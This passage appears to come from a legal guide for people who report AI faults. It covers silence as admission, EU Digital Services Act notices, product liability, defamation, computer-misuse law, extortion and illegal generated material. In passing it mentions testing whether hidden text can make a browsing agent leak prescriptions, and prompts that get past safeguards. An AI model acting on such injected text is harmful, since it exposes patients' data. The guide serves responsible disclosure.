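Rule 801(d)(2)(B) allows a court to treat a party as having adopted someone else's statement, and silence is sometimes enough. For silence to count, the party must have received and understood the statement, been able to answer, and been in a situation where a reasonable person would have denied it if it were untrue. A sender might argue on this basis that the company would have denied her claim if it were false.

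Unsolicited letters seldom meet the last condition. In *A. B. Leach & Co. v. Peirson* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that a man can't create evidence for himself by writing a letter, any more than he can make someone pay for goods by sending them unordered. The English Court of Appeal had reached much the same conclusion in *Wiedemann v. Walpole* (1891), about a man who didn't answer letters claiming that he had promised marriage. The pharmacist therefore gains nothing by adding "if I don't hear from you by 30 April, I will assume you agree".

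An unanswered notice may carry more weight between people who already do business together. Suppose a hospital licenses the chatbot, and its manager writes to the developer's account manager: "You told us on Tuesday's call that the warnings stop after forty messages. Please correct me if I misunderstood." If the account manager answers all the other e-mails that week but never corrects this one, a court could reasonably treat that as some evidence that he made the statement.

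### The Digital Services Act

Some European statutes attach consequences to a notice. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores material for its users isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access.

Article 16 requires such companies to provide an electronic way to report illegal content. A notice gives the company actual knowledge of a specific item if a careful employee could tell from the notice, without detailed legal analysis, that the item is illegal. The sender should explain why the item is illegal, give its exact web address, and state that she believes in good faith that her notice is accurate and complete. She must normally include her name and e-mail address, except in reports of sexual offences against children. The company has to confirm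 receipt and later tell her its decision, each "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days for either.

An AI developer has these duties only where it hosts material for other people. Hugging Face clearly does, because its users upload models. A developer probably also hosts material when users publish their chats through shared links. Article 6 is much less certain to cover a chatbot's private answers, because it concerns information that users provide, and the model generates those answers.

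If Jane Doe lived in the EU and OpenAI hosted one of the reports about her at a public link, she could send the link and explain why the report was illegal under her country's law. OpenAI would then have to decide what to do about that page. Her actual notice, as quoted in the complaint, gave no web address and mainly asked for a ban. Article 16 wouldn't help the pharmacist, because a wrong answer about a painkiller is dangerous but probably not illegal content.

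Someone whose report of an AI fault goes unanswered might be able to find out whether anyone opened it by requesting her personal data from the company. Articles 12 and 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally give the company one month to answer, and Britain has an equivalent rule. Staff notes on her report may well include such data. The company doesn't have to discuss the fault, and it can extend the deadline for complex requests and withhold some material to protect other people or trade secrets.

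### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they knew of the defect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

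It applies quite directly to AI developers, because it counts software as a product however it is supplied, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free, open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or loss of property or data that the victim didn't use only for work. Tern's unwanted invitations cause none of these.

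A notice can still help an injured person prove her claim. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. An earlier notice makes the claim more plausible, and its ticket number, if it has one, identifies a record she can request. If the manufacturer does not comply with the order, the court presumes the product was defective.

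The notice may also defeat a manufacturer's defence that it isn't liable because nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This would be hard to argue about a fault that a pharmacist found at home. Member states may drop this defence, so the outcome could differ between them. A manufacturer that still controls its software also can't blame a defect on events after release if it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

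A notice can also work against its sender. An injured person generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If the sender is the injured person and described all three in an e-mail to the company on 3 March, the company can use that e-mail to show that the three years had started by then. Waiting for a reply doesn't necessarily pause the three-year period.

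It is less clear whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. According to the revised directive's recitals, information isn't a product, and a developer could argue that a wrong dose is only information. The patient's best reply is that his claim is about software that stops giving warnings after forty messages.

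The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability, with rules for fault-based claims, but Kierans and colleagues note that the proposal had been abandoned by early 2025. National law therefore still governs negligence claims, where a company's knowledge matters most. Britain isn't bound by the revised directive and still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is uncertain whether that Act covers software supplied without a physical product.

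### Defamation and two accounts of one silence

The sender of a notice takes on legal risks, including liability for defamation, which is a false statement to other people that damages someone's reputation. A notice sent only to a company can't defame that company, but falsely accusing a named engineer of hiding test results could defame the engineer, because the employer reads the accusation. It is safer to describe the event and leave out the name unless the recipient needs it.

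The sender's legal risk grows when she publishes. Suppose she wrote to a developer on 10 January about wrong doses given by its AI system and had heard nothing by 1 March. She could post "the company ignored a deadly flaw" or "no reply had been received by 1 March".

| Words | What she may have to prove |
|---|---|
| "The company ignored" | Someone there received the notice, understood it and chose to do nothing |
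| "a flaw" | The fault exists, and the developer's system causes it |
| "deadly" | The fault has killed someone, or realistically could |
| "No reply had been received" | She wrote to a working address and checked everywhere a reply might have arrived |
| "by 1 March" | Nothing had come by the end of that day |

She can prove the second sentence with her sent mail and inbox. To prove the first, she would need the company's internal messages and probably a medical expert. If she got an automatic reply, she should write "no substantive reply", because "no reply" would be false.

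Careful wording doesn't always protect a writer from a defamation claim, because English courts give words the meaning an ordinary reader would take from the whole publication. If she puts "no reply had been received by 1 March" under a photograph of a dead patient, readers may well take it to mean that the company let the patient die.

She can still criticise the company, for example by writing "I think they are taking a dangerous fault too lightly. They haven't answered my letter of 10 January." This states an opinion and the fact it rests on, so in England it could qualify for the defence of honest opinion. The Defamation Act 2013 also protects statements that the publisher reasonably believed it was in the public interest to publish, and asking the company for its side first helps to show that her belief was reasonable.

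The burden of proof in defamation differs between countries. In England the defendant must prove that a factual statement is substantially true, though a company can sue only if the statement has caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. In the United States the company usually has to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern is false. If a court considers the company a public figure, as it probably would a large AI developer, the company must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Even a claim that fails can be expensive to defend against, and only some US states have strong laws that allow weak claims to be dismissed early.

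### Testing, contracts and computer misuse

If someone breaches a developer's terms of use by asking its chatbot for harmful output, the developer is more likely to close the account than to sue, because it would have to prove a loss to win substantial damages. A sender can lower the risk by using her own account, running only the tests she needs, and reading any bounty's confidentiality terms before accepting them.

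In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids most standard contract terms that stop customers from publishing honest reviews or assessments of a product. It doesn't cover employment contracts, for which whistleblower law matters more, and it doesn't entitle anyone to publish trade secrets.

Computer-misuse law is more serious because it can lead to prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone allowed to use part of a system breaks one of the act's main provisions only by entering an area that is off limits to her, not by using the permitted part for a bad purpose. This suggests that typing a forbidden question into one's own chatbot account is not a crime under the act. The court left open whether a contract alone can put an area off limits,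 and it is uncertain how a judge would treat a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bad medical advice, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a defence for good-faith research.

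Testers are most likely to get into trouble over other people's data. The pharmacist should invent two patients and use accounts she controls to check whether hidden text can make the browsing agent leak prescriptions. If a real patient's prescription appears, she should stop, keep no more than she needs to describe what happened, and tell the company. Continuing in order to see how many more she can reach would make the report more dramatic, but it would also look much more like an attack.

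### Demands for money

Someone who reports a flaw to a company and writes "Pay me $5,000 or I will publish on 1 July" may be committing a crime, even if the flaw is real. California's extortion law covers obtaining money by threatening to expose a secret or disgrace someone, even if the secret is true. In England, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that she has reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to enforce it.

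A demand for money can be extortion even if the company pays it through a bounty programme. In 2016 two hackers who had copied the data of millions of Uber's users demanded money from the company, which paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme. Both later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion.

These offences concern money or other things of value, so asking for an answer or a fix by a certain date is much safer than asking for payment. A sender can write, "I plan to publish a description on 1 July and am not asking for payment", which states her plan without offering to stay silent for money. If she wants a reward, she should claim it through the company's published programme, at the listed rates, and never link it to whether she publishes. An offer of paid consulting in the same e-mail as a publication date can look like a threat even if she didn't intend one.

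### Material that is illegal to keep or send

A sender who finds that an image generator produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by saving one as proof. Longpre and colleagues note that Google sends people to a separate form for reporting illegal content.

American law gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three such images, promptly and in good faith destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets no one else see them. She could lose that defence by sending one to the developer or a journalist. In Britain, a legitimate reason for possessing an image is a defence, but courts treat it narrowly, and downloading an image can count as the more serious offence of making one. Laws also differ on whether a wholly artificial image is illegal.

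She shouldn't repeat the prompt to measure how often it works, take a screenshot, or ask another researcher to check. She should write down the product, the time and what happened, and report it to the police or an official hotline, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A link to the session may open the image, so she should give it only to the police or hotline. She can send the developer a notice that describes the failure in words and gives the time and the account, so its staff can find the record.

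Text can also create legal risk. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a chatbot's instructions for a chemical weapon could count as such information. Academic research and journalism can be reasonable excuses. A hobbyist who tests chatbots has a less certain defence, so she should stop once an answer shows that the safeguard has failed, and ask a lawyer before keeping a copy.
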